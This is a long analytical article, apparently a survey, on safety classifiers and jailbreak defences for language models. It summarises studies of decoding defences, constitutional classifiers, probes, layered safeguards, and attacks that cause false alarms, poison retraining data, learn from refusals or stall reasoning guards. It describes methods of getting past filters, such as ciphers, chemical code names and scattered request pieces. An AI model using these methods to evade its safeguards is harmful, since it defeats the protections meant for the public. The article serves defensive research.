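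The extra check also makes the system refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless requests that look risky, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 83% with WildGuard, but only from 33% to 36% with Llama Guard 3. A developer who then raised the threshold to allow those requests would again let some harmful ones through, possibly in families that the filter used to catch.

The last row of the table also shows what happens when attackers can switch to another attack. It counts a request as broken if at least one of the 11 attacks works on it, so blocking one attack protects a request only if none of the others work on it. Decoding cut WildGuard's average attack success rate from 19% to 11%, but an attacker who could choose any of the 11 still succeeded on 68% of requests, down from 77%.

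Because the two defences fail against different attacks, Zhang and colleagues also tried combining them. An attacker who could choose any of the tested attacks then succeeded on 30% of requests, compared with 43% for the best configuration in their main experiment. Over-refusal stayed at 84%. They tested the combination with only one guard and one target model.

### How often true worsening appears

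In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight defences that adjust either a model's internal activations or its choice of words as it writes. They tested each defence against seven attacks on three models and also measured the undefended models, so we can count how often a defence made a model more vulnerable. The survey by Xu and colleagues allows a similar count for five other defences, including a guard model and a safety reminder added to the prompt, because it reports the proportion by which each defence reduced an attack's success.

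| Comparison | Results | Attack success rose | Rose by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight defences (Dang and colleagues) | 168 | 20 | 3 |
| Five defences (Xu and colleagues) | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoding added to five guards (Zhang and colleagues) | 55 | 10 | 3 |
| SemanticSmooth (Zhang and colleagues) | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Large rises appear in 8 of 364 results, or about 2%. Most of the smaller ones could be chance.

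It is far more common for a defence to have little effect on other attacks than to weaken the system against them. Dang and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and attack. In three, the undefended model already stopped about 90% of attempts, which left little room for improvement. Across the other 18, 43 of the 144 results changed by less than 10 points in either direction. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, a defence cut an attack's success by less than 30% in 25 of the 130 results. On Llama-3 8B, for example, Llama Guard completely stopped an attack that adapts its prompt to the target model but had no effect on two attacks in which a language model writes and refines the prompts.

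These counts are a rough guide because they come from only three studies. Researchers have usually tuned the defences they publish, and they have little reason to publish one that backfires. Most of the attacks were not designed to beat the defence being tested. Few of the defences are patches for a single attack family, so the counts are better evidence about adding a defence than about retraining a filter on one new attack.

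Even if hardening rarely weakens a system against other attacks, the exceptions can matter a great deal, because an attacker needs only one attack family that works. Zhang and colleagues tested decoding on ten combinations of guard and target model. For an attacker who can choose among all 11 attacks, the improvement was not statistically significant in any combination after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It was significant in nine of the ten when they left out the programming attack, which had largely cancelled the gains against the others.

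The biggest losses also tended to come where the system had been strong. All three large losses that Dang and colleagues reported involved attacks that the undefended model had stopped about nine times out of ten. With a defence called CAST, for instance, Qwen2.5 stopped 73% of fluent machine-written jailbreaks, up from 47%, but only 68% of gibberish attacks, down from 88%. Llama Guard 3 had stopped the programming attack almost completely before decoding was added. A developer who tests a patch only against attacks that currently work would miss these losses.

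## How broad classifiers work and what they gain

A developer can also build a filter by starting from the harm instead of known attacks. The developer writes down what users must not be able to obtain, generates examples of people asking for it in many styles and languages, and trains a classifier on those examples. Since May 2025, Anthropic has relied on filters of this kind, which cover a narrow range of subjects in many wordings, to guard against chemical and biological weapons.

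Narrowing the subject a filter covers makes its rules easier to write and leaves fewer harmless requests close to the boundary. But researchers who tried to forbid only one subject found that this doesn't make the filter robust.

### One forbidden subject

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to stop language models from helping anyone make a bomb while still allowing everything else. They counted an answer as harmful only if it went well beyond Wikipedia and would enable a middle-school student to build a lethal device. People judged the answers. If a program had judged them, a developer could have used the same program as the filter and been guaranteed a perfect score.

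The team tested ordinary refusal training, extra training on 3,725 known attacks, and five separate classifiers. The attacks included a set of 321 existing jailbreaks, prompts that a second language model refined by trial and error, and a plainly worded question about an unusual kind of bomb. The table shows how often these three succeeded against some of the models without a classifier.

| Model | Existing jailbreaks | Refined prompts | Unusual bomb |
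|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0.03% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.06% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with extra training (three versions) | 0% | 0% | 10% to 60% |

The extra training worked against the first two attacks, which resembled its examples, but it didn't prepare the model for the third, even though that attack hid nothing. The percentages in the last column are rough because each comes from only ten answers.

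The team measured what share of harmless requests each classifier would have to refuse to block every successful jailbreak they had found. They counted anything above 5% as a failure, and all five classifiers failed against at least one attack. The best of them, which used GPT-4o, had to refuse 0.24% of harmless requests to block the unusual bomb attack, but it failed completely against text written to mislead the classifier itself.

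Wang and colleagues then built their own filter, also with GPT-4o. It read the question and answer together and worked through a checklist covering attempts at manipulation, requests for dangerous information, and answers that provided it. A simple program blocked the exchange if the classifier answered "yes" to any item or didn't follow the expected format.

This filter withstood four of the five kinds of attack while refusing 0.12% of harmless requests. Participants in an open challenge found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used them to improve the instructions. But one of the 321 existing jailbreaks consistently got through. The checklist gave a verdict but no adjustable score, so the team could not lower a threshold to catch that jailbreak.

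The researchers attributed the failure to the limits of writing a classifier's instructions by hand. Classifiers that other developers had trained on examples blocked all 321 jailbreaks, so the researchers suggested training their own classifier the same way. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which published a trained filter the following month.

### From written rules to a trained filter

The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* is named after its written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. One list of rules describes forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production. Another describes allowed content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and gives the classifier examples of harmless requests that are close to the forbidden ones.

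To turn the rules into training data, Anthropic has a language model without refusal training write requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then produces altered versions by translating the text, paraphrasing it, putting it in the style of known jailbreaks, or combining these changes. A model given descriptions of jailbreak techniques also writes new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. Finally, Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

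The training data for the first version included altered copies of both harmful and harmless examples. Classifiers trained on collections of attacks learn shortcuts, such as treating French or role-play as a sign of harm. Those shortcuts don't work when harmless requests also appear in French or as role-play, so the classifier has to rely on something the forbidden requests share in every version, which is more likely to be their subject.

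The developer can also easily extend the method to a new harm by changing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for an attack. Anthropic first tried training a model to refuse successful attacks, but found that the refusals did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code.

Attack detection improved with more training data, and generally with more kinds of alteration. Larger classifiers also did better, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

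The first version had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens t₁, …, t_T, the system stops the text if

max over i of p(harmful | t₁, …, tᵢ) > threshold

so a single high estimate at any point is enough. The user has already seen the text before that point, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

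### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to use one technique to get answers to all ten questions they were given about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The answers had to contain at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that met this standard.

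But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result shows only that a filter too strict for practical use can resist attack for a long time.

The attackers did get some harmful information. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard, and over 30 contained a successful answer to the easiest one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps.

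Anthropic's reason, which resembles OpenAI's for cyberattacks, is that an amateur needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For 20 steps it is about 0.004%. This argument is good for amateurs who depend on the model for everything, but much weaker for an expert who lacks only one step or anyone who can find the missing steps elsewhere.

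The difference in standards also partly explains the contrast with the bomb study. Wang and colleagues wanted a defence with no failures, and Anthropic's prototype would not have met that standard either.

Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

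For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered Claude model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. In the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

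The most successful methods were familiar, including ciphers, role-play and harmless-sounding code names for dangerous chemicals. Training on many styles evidently made these methods harder to use but did not stop them completely.

The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have responded to accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

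### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the first version. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. The input classifier may not flag the pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by using code names for chemicals. The output classifier doesn't receive the question, so it may be unable to decode the names.

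Each classifier lacks information that the other has. The successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message, then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. If the message sets up a code, the classifier can use the message to interpret the answer. Requests split into scattered pieces also become easier to detect once the model starts to reassemble them.

Disguises of this kind also hurt attackers by making the model's answers less accurate. When Anthropic tried two of the attacks on Claude Opus 4, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

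The exchange classifier did well in testing but used 50% more computing power than the first version, because a larger model now processed every answer. Anthropic reduced the computation in two stages, first by putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, then by replacing the smaller one with a linear probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions at the half-detail standard.

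| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

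Testers found vulnerabilities less than half as often with the exchange classifier, and least often with the final system, but they found very few in total. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the first system only about one time in 20. Both calculations treat attempts as interchangeable, although the testers, questions and rewards varied.

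Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. They also found none for the previous system under a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that earlier system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

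The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05%. In the table, where all four systems cover the same subjects, the older design's rate is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The saving in computing power is much clearer. The final system adds only about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

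### Why the probe is so cheap

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed. If a is the list of activations at one token, the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

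The difficult part is training the probe to judge an unfinished answer, because each label applies to the whole exchange and many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, since one of its two copies is labelled harmful.

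Anthropic avoids this by giving more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to indicate harm. The innocent opening of a harmful answer then counts for almost nothing, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer counts heavily, because a single high score can stop the text. Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word doesn't get an exchange flagged.

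Of about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, about 1.4% succeeded against the best probe, close to the rate for a classifier that needs much more compute, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The test was static, so the result may not hold against attackers who adapt.

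### The Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic extended them to most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and because the model had become much better at real scientific work. For example, the underlying model could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

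At launch in June 2026, almost any question about biology went to a less capable model. A filter this broad is harder to bypass by rewording, because the attacker has to hide that the request concerns biology at all. But people who wanted help with their lab results or coursework also got the less capable model.

Anthropic narrowed the filter in August. The company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new filter passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Fable 5 became available for everyday health questions, education and more clinical work. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

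It is much less clear whether the new filter is as hard to get around. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate or jailbreak results. A classifier can recognise plainly worded requests as well as before and still be easier to bypass with disguised ones.

If a classifier permits some requests on a dangerous subject, an attacker no longer has to hide the subject and can try to make a forbidden request look like a permitted one, such as a clinical question. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. However, more detailed rules can also help a classifier tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. In the original experiments, robustness fell when Anthropic left out the rules for harmless content.

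Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contains the most relevant later evidence. The company ran bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September, which included the August change. It then built an automated attacker and tested it on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the attacker matched or beat the best human result within 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

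This shows that automation can make attacks much faster to find. It doesn't show whether the newer classifiers are weaker, because the update compares the attackers with each other and doesn't give success rates for each classifier. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards. Its system card has a section on the robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards but none on the robustness of the biological ones.

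The August change made the model more useful, but no published evidence shows whether the filter stayed as robust. To find out, Anthropic would need to run the same jailbreaks against the old and new classifiers, using only requests that both should block. It would also need to give attackers time to develop new jailbreaks against each version.

### The arithmetic of layers

Besides classifiers, Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report lists access controls, threat intelligence, a bug bounty, rapid response and a slower review of past conversations. Such layers can miss many of the same attacks, judging by OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6.

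Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the share is still 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. In general,

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

A developer who tests each layer separately learns the first factor but not the other two.

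Even a small shared blind spot greatly increases the share of attacks that get past all three layers. In the table, each layer misses 10% of attacks overall. Some attacks get past all three layers for a common reason, and the layers' other misses are independent.

| Attacks in the shared blind spot | Attacks that pass all three layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

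With a shared blind spot of only 1%, about ten times as many attacks get through as with independent layers. A fourth layer with the same miss rate and blind spot would reduce the share of attacks that get through only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while one that missed 10% of attacks independently of the others would reduce it to about 0.11%. The blind spot matters more when attackers adapt, because they can keep using whatever works there.

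In Anthropic's first tests, on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, the attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no safeguards and 14% with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had succeeded against the other layers. The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer useful.

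Two layers are more likely to make different errors if they use different information. A probe uses activations and a separate classifier uses text, which may be why they complement each other. But Anthropic trains both on data that comes from the same constitution. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous technique, both may miss it. Account monitoring is more independent because it draws on more than a single exchange.

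Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to how well they classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, which left nothing to examine in the later review that should have caught the classifiers' misses.

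Anthropic eventually searched the full transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own staff or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered problems of this kind.

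## What a general safeguard gives an attacker to aim at

A mistaken setting left Anthropic's contractor platforms unfiltered, but attackers can also make a safeguard fail on purpose. Besides getting harmful requests past it, they can trick it into blocking harmless ones, slip misleading examples into its training data, learn from its refusals or slow it down. Adding a safeguard therefore expands the system's attack surface, the points at which an attacker can influence the system or learn from it.

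Any filter adds some attack surface. For example, someone who can insert gibberish into another person's messages can trigger a perplexity filter. But a general safeguard usually blocks messages for more reasons, uses a larger model and needs more training data, so attackers have more to target.

| What the safeguard adds | What its developer assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
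| A power to block | Nobody can make harmless requests look harmful | Users lose the service |
| A model that reads untrusted text | The text doesn't influence how the model judges it | The model gives wrong verdicts, in either direction |
| A supply of training data | The attacks collected for retraining are what they seem | The next version of the filter learns something false |
| Visible responses | Refusals tell an attacker nothing useful | Attackers find weak points faster |
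| A demand for computing time | Each check takes about as long as usual | Work stalls, or goes ahead unchecked |

### False alarms as an attack on users

Most research on safety filters concerns harmful requests that get through. An attacker may instead want the filter to block harmless requests, so that other people can't use the service. This is a denial-of-service attack, though such attacks usually work by flooding a service with traffic.

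Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how easily an attacker can make a filter reject harmless requests. They considered a user whose software adds a fixed template to every message. The attacker inserts a short piece of text into the template, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software or persuading the user to install a new template. The filter then receives that text with every message and may reject whatever the user asks, even a maths problem.

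The researchers kept the added text short and vague so that someone looking through the template would be less likely to notice it. The table shows the share of harmless requests it blocked.

| Model | What the attacker could use | Text at the end of the message | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's internal parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only its answers | 85.1% | 51.3% |
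| GPT-3.5 | Only its answers | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Only its answers | 15.5% | 12.0% |

About 30 characters of added text, limited to English words, were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. Short messages were the easiest to block, presumably because the added text made up more of the filter's input. Newer versions of Llama Guard were also more vulnerable. Across the seven settings in which the attacker could use the model's parameters, the average success rate was 76% on the first version, 90% on the second and 93% on the third. The team concludes that developers of such filters have paid too little attention to false alarms that attackers trigger on purpose.

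GPT-4o resisted much better than Llama Guard 3, which the team attributes to reasoning. The comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways and the test measured GPT-4o's own refusals rather than the decisions of a separate filter. Text prepared on one model often failed on another. Text that worked on Llama Guard 3 caused 65.8% of requests to be blocked on Llama Guard 2, a close relative, but 0.7% on GPT-4o.

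An attacker who can edit a user's software could do plenty of other damage. This attack's advantage is that the user may mistake it for an overcautious filter and complain to the wrong company. The results are better evidence of how easily a few words can change a filter's decision than of how often anyone will try this.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues studied an attack that needs no access to the user's software. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of ordinary pictures, such as landscapes or pet photos, and posts them online. When other people download the pictures and use them in requests, the service's guard model rejects those requests. Similar small pixel changes also fooled the image classifiers in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments.

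The attacker can't know what people will ask about a picture, so the changes have to work with any text. The team altered about 200 everyday photographs and tested them on four guard models with realistic requests, such as requests for help editing or sharing the image. Under the looser of two limits on the pixel changes, the altered pictures caused false alarms 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the guard and the set of photographs, compared with at most 0.4% for the originals.

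The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. In about four out of five cases, the team got the image version of Llama Guard to flag a harmless picture under a chosen category, either violent crimes or sex-related crimes. A false flag like this could harm users more than a rejected request, because some services investigate or ban accounts that seem to break the rules repeatedly.

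The attack is limited mainly by its need for the guard model's internal parameters. Anyone can download those of an open-weight model, but companies usually keep their own filters private. Pictures made for one of the four guards triggered the others less than 4% of the time.

Cleaning up the input has worked poorly. Compressing the pictures reduced the attack's success only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two published defences for text, one that randomly alters the prompt and one that adds protective text to it. Both reduced the false alarms provoked by the attack but left the filter nearly useless, since it caught less than 30% of harmful content and blocked more than 10% of harmless requests.

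The pictures rarely fool a second guard, so a developer could block a request only if two different guards both flag it. That would stop most of these false alarms, at least until attackers learned to target both guards at once, but it would also make the filter easier to get past. If each guard misses 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, a system that blocks when either guard flags a request misses 1%, while one that requires both flags misses 19%. A developer could block on a single flag for the most dangerous subjects and require both for the rest.

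### How false alarms push a developer to relax the filter

Causing false alarms can also help an attacker get harmful requests through. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rapid Poison* that a company can't keep using a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. An attacker who causes enough false alarms may push the company to raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more jailbreaks through.

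The filter in the earlier bell-curve example stops 95 of 100 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. If an attacker's text or pictures end up in 20,000 harmless requests and raise their scores by two standard deviations, the filter blocks about 10,500 harmless requests. To get back to 5,000 by moving the threshold alone, the developer would have to let through 10 harmful requests instead of 5.

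Even then, the attacker would have caused about two thirds of the remaining false alarms. The altered requests score higher than ordinary harmless ones, so raising the threshold unblocks fewer of them while still reducing protection.

Huang and colleagues tested whether attackers can cause false alarms, but not how a company would respond. Companies do respond to ordinary false alarms. Anthropic, for example, narrowed the Fable 5 biology filter because of them, although it did more than raise the threshold.

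Users can also respond by leaving. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are forcing cybersecurity companies to combine several models and to run open-weight models themselves. In *The safety penalty*, on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to attacks. Cisco sells security products, and neither article is about provoked refusals. But if ordinary refusals can drive customers to models they run themselves, provoked ones presumably can too, and the original developer's filters and monitoring don't cover those models.

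Before moving the threshold, a developer should check what the blocked requests have in common. If thousands of them share an odd phrase or the same picture, that suggests an attack, and the developer can deal with that phrase or picture directly. Regularly running the filter on a private, fixed set of harmless requests also helps. If false alarms rise in live traffic but not on the fixed set, the rise comes from a change in the traffic rather than in the filter.

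### Untrusted text and poisoned training data

A guard model has to read text written by the people it is supposed to stop. Its developer assumes that the model will judge this text without being swayed by it, but attackers have broken this assumption. In experiments by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, added text made harmless requests look harmful. In the bomb study, text aimed at the best classifier tested made harmful answers look harmless.

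This is a bigger problem with AI agents, which browse websites, run code or use other software for a user. The guard then also has to read web pages and files that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Developers can train the guard to judge everything it reads and never follow it as instructions, and they can accept its verdict only in a fixed format, as the bomb study's own filter did. These measures make the guard harder to manipulate but don't guarantee a correct verdict.

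Retraining gives an attacker longer-lasting influence. A developer who retrains a filter on examples of new attacks assumes that the examples are genuine. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who corrupts about 1% of the training data can make the retrained filter block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind, or miss most harmful ones.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a language model screened the reported attacks before the developer used them for training. It missed about 10% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. In the second, the developer generated the training examples with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its material. In a test where the attacker targeted questions about law, this cut false alarms on the subject from 98% to 0%. They warn that an attacker who adapted to the defence could do better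 than their attack, which was fixed in advance.

Developers should also measure false alarms separately for each subject after retraining, because an average can hide a large increase in one subject. If questions about law make up 0.1% of traffic, a filter that blocks every one of them raises the overall false alarm rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### What a refusal gives away

Users can see when a system refuses a request, and often how. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that an attacker can defeat layered filters one after another if the system's responses show which layer blocked a request. They recommend making all refusals look alike, whether from a filter or the main model. The time a system takes to refuse can also reveal which layer stopped the request, so they suggest running every request through all the layers even after one has flagged it.

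When refusals are uniform, a user whose harmless request set off a false alarm can't tell whether to rephrase it, apply for special access or report a fault. A developer could still explain the decision to verified customers, or through an appeals process too slow for an attacker to use for testing.

Even when all refusals look the same, many yes-or-no answers can help an attacker work out where a classifier's boundary lies. Companies can limit how many answers an attacker collects by restricting repeated attempts and watching for accounts that keep triggering the filter. These limits are less effective against attackers who practice on a similar filter of their own. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies to train their filters on private data and not to release the filters or close variants of them.

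A refusal might also reveal something about the material that the user submitted. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, argues that when a safeguard stops a model from helping with code, the refusal can be a sign of a flaw in the code, which defenders can then investigate. Attackers could presumably use the same sign. CrowdStrike sells security software and is making a claim about a technique that it named itself.

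How much an attacker learns from a refusal depends on how often the filter also blocks requests about sound code. Suppose 10% of files contain a serious flaw, and the filter blocks 60% of requests about those files and 20% of requests about sound files. A file that triggers a refusal then has a 25% chance of being flawed, up from 10%. That may help an attacker decide which files to check first, though three out of four refusals would still concern sound code. An attacker would learn nothing from a refusal if the filter blocked requests about both kinds of file equally often.

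A filter that reads the model's answer would probably reveal more than one that reads only the request, because the model may have found the flaw by the time it answers. A developer could avoid this by deciding whether to refuse from the type of request alone, before the model examines the code, but the filter would then also refuse people whose code has no dangerous flaw.

### Thinking time as a defence and as a target

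Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can give them more computing time to do more of this reasoning. This could be a very general safeguard, since it isn't fitted to any particular attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

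In one set of experiments, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model read a web page containing planted instructions.

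On some tasks, letting the model think a little longer helped the attacker at first, because with almost no thinking time it couldn't follow the attacker's instructions properly.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get answers that OpenAI's policies forbid on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. The team then tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels.

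| Level of thinking time | Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of thinking time as at the lowest. For prompts found at other levels, the top three levels differed little, so most of the benefit came from the first increases in thinking time.

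More thinking didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. In another test, an attacking model had up to 25 tries at getting information relevant to a harmful request, and it succeeded within a few tries however long the target had reasoned. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a dual-use question that OpenAI's policy allowed. The automated judge still compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted it as a success.

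Past-tense questions caused a similar problem. When a request for help with plagiarism was reworded as a question about how people used to plagiarise, the model answered with general information. Zaremba and colleagues argue that such answers may not break any rule, so these tests partly measure how the judge's standard differs from the policy. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar case, but it can't determine what should be forbidden when the rule is vague.

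If a defence depends on thinking time, attackers have a reason to change how long the model thinks. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" attack, which makes the model cut its reasoning short. It was much more effective on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Attackers may also try to make the model think for too long. The team named this "nerd sniping" after noticing that models sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. This shows that a long check isn't necessarily careful, but it doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could lead to both.

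The researchers suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning, and a developer can also monitor for unusually long reasoning. The monitor needs to compare the length of reasoning across requests of similar difficulty, because a simple question should take less thought than a hard one.

A later paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), found that smaller open models also benefit from more reasoning, but that longer reasoning makes a model less robust if an attacker can read the intermediate steps. One likely reason is that more steps give the model more chances to write something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of containing forbidden information, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Hiding the steps removes this problem but makes the model's decisions harder for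 outsiders to check.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so it recommends training on attacks to increase the benefit. Developers who rely on longer reasoning therefore still need to collect examples of attacks.

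Guard models that reason have the same weakness, and other people's work may have to wait for them. When a guard has to approve each action of an AI agent, the agent can't continue until the guard finishes. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted in a web page or document can make the guard write a far longer safety analysis than the action requires. Across eight models, the planted text made guards write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six older methods for slowing down language models increased guards' output by at most 20%.

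In tests with complete agent systems, the longest delays ranged from 18 times the normal checking time, for an agent operating a desktop computer, to 148 times, for a group of cooperating agents. At 148 times the normal time, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. If several agents share one guard, a single planted document can also delay agents that never opened it.

An obvious remedy is to put a time limit on the check, but the developer must then decide what the agent does when time runs out. If the agent may proceed, an attacker can get a dangerous action through by slowing down the check. If it must stop, the attacker can use the same delay to deny service to the user. More capable guards don't necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues found that they could get into even longer loops because they followed the planted material more faithfully.

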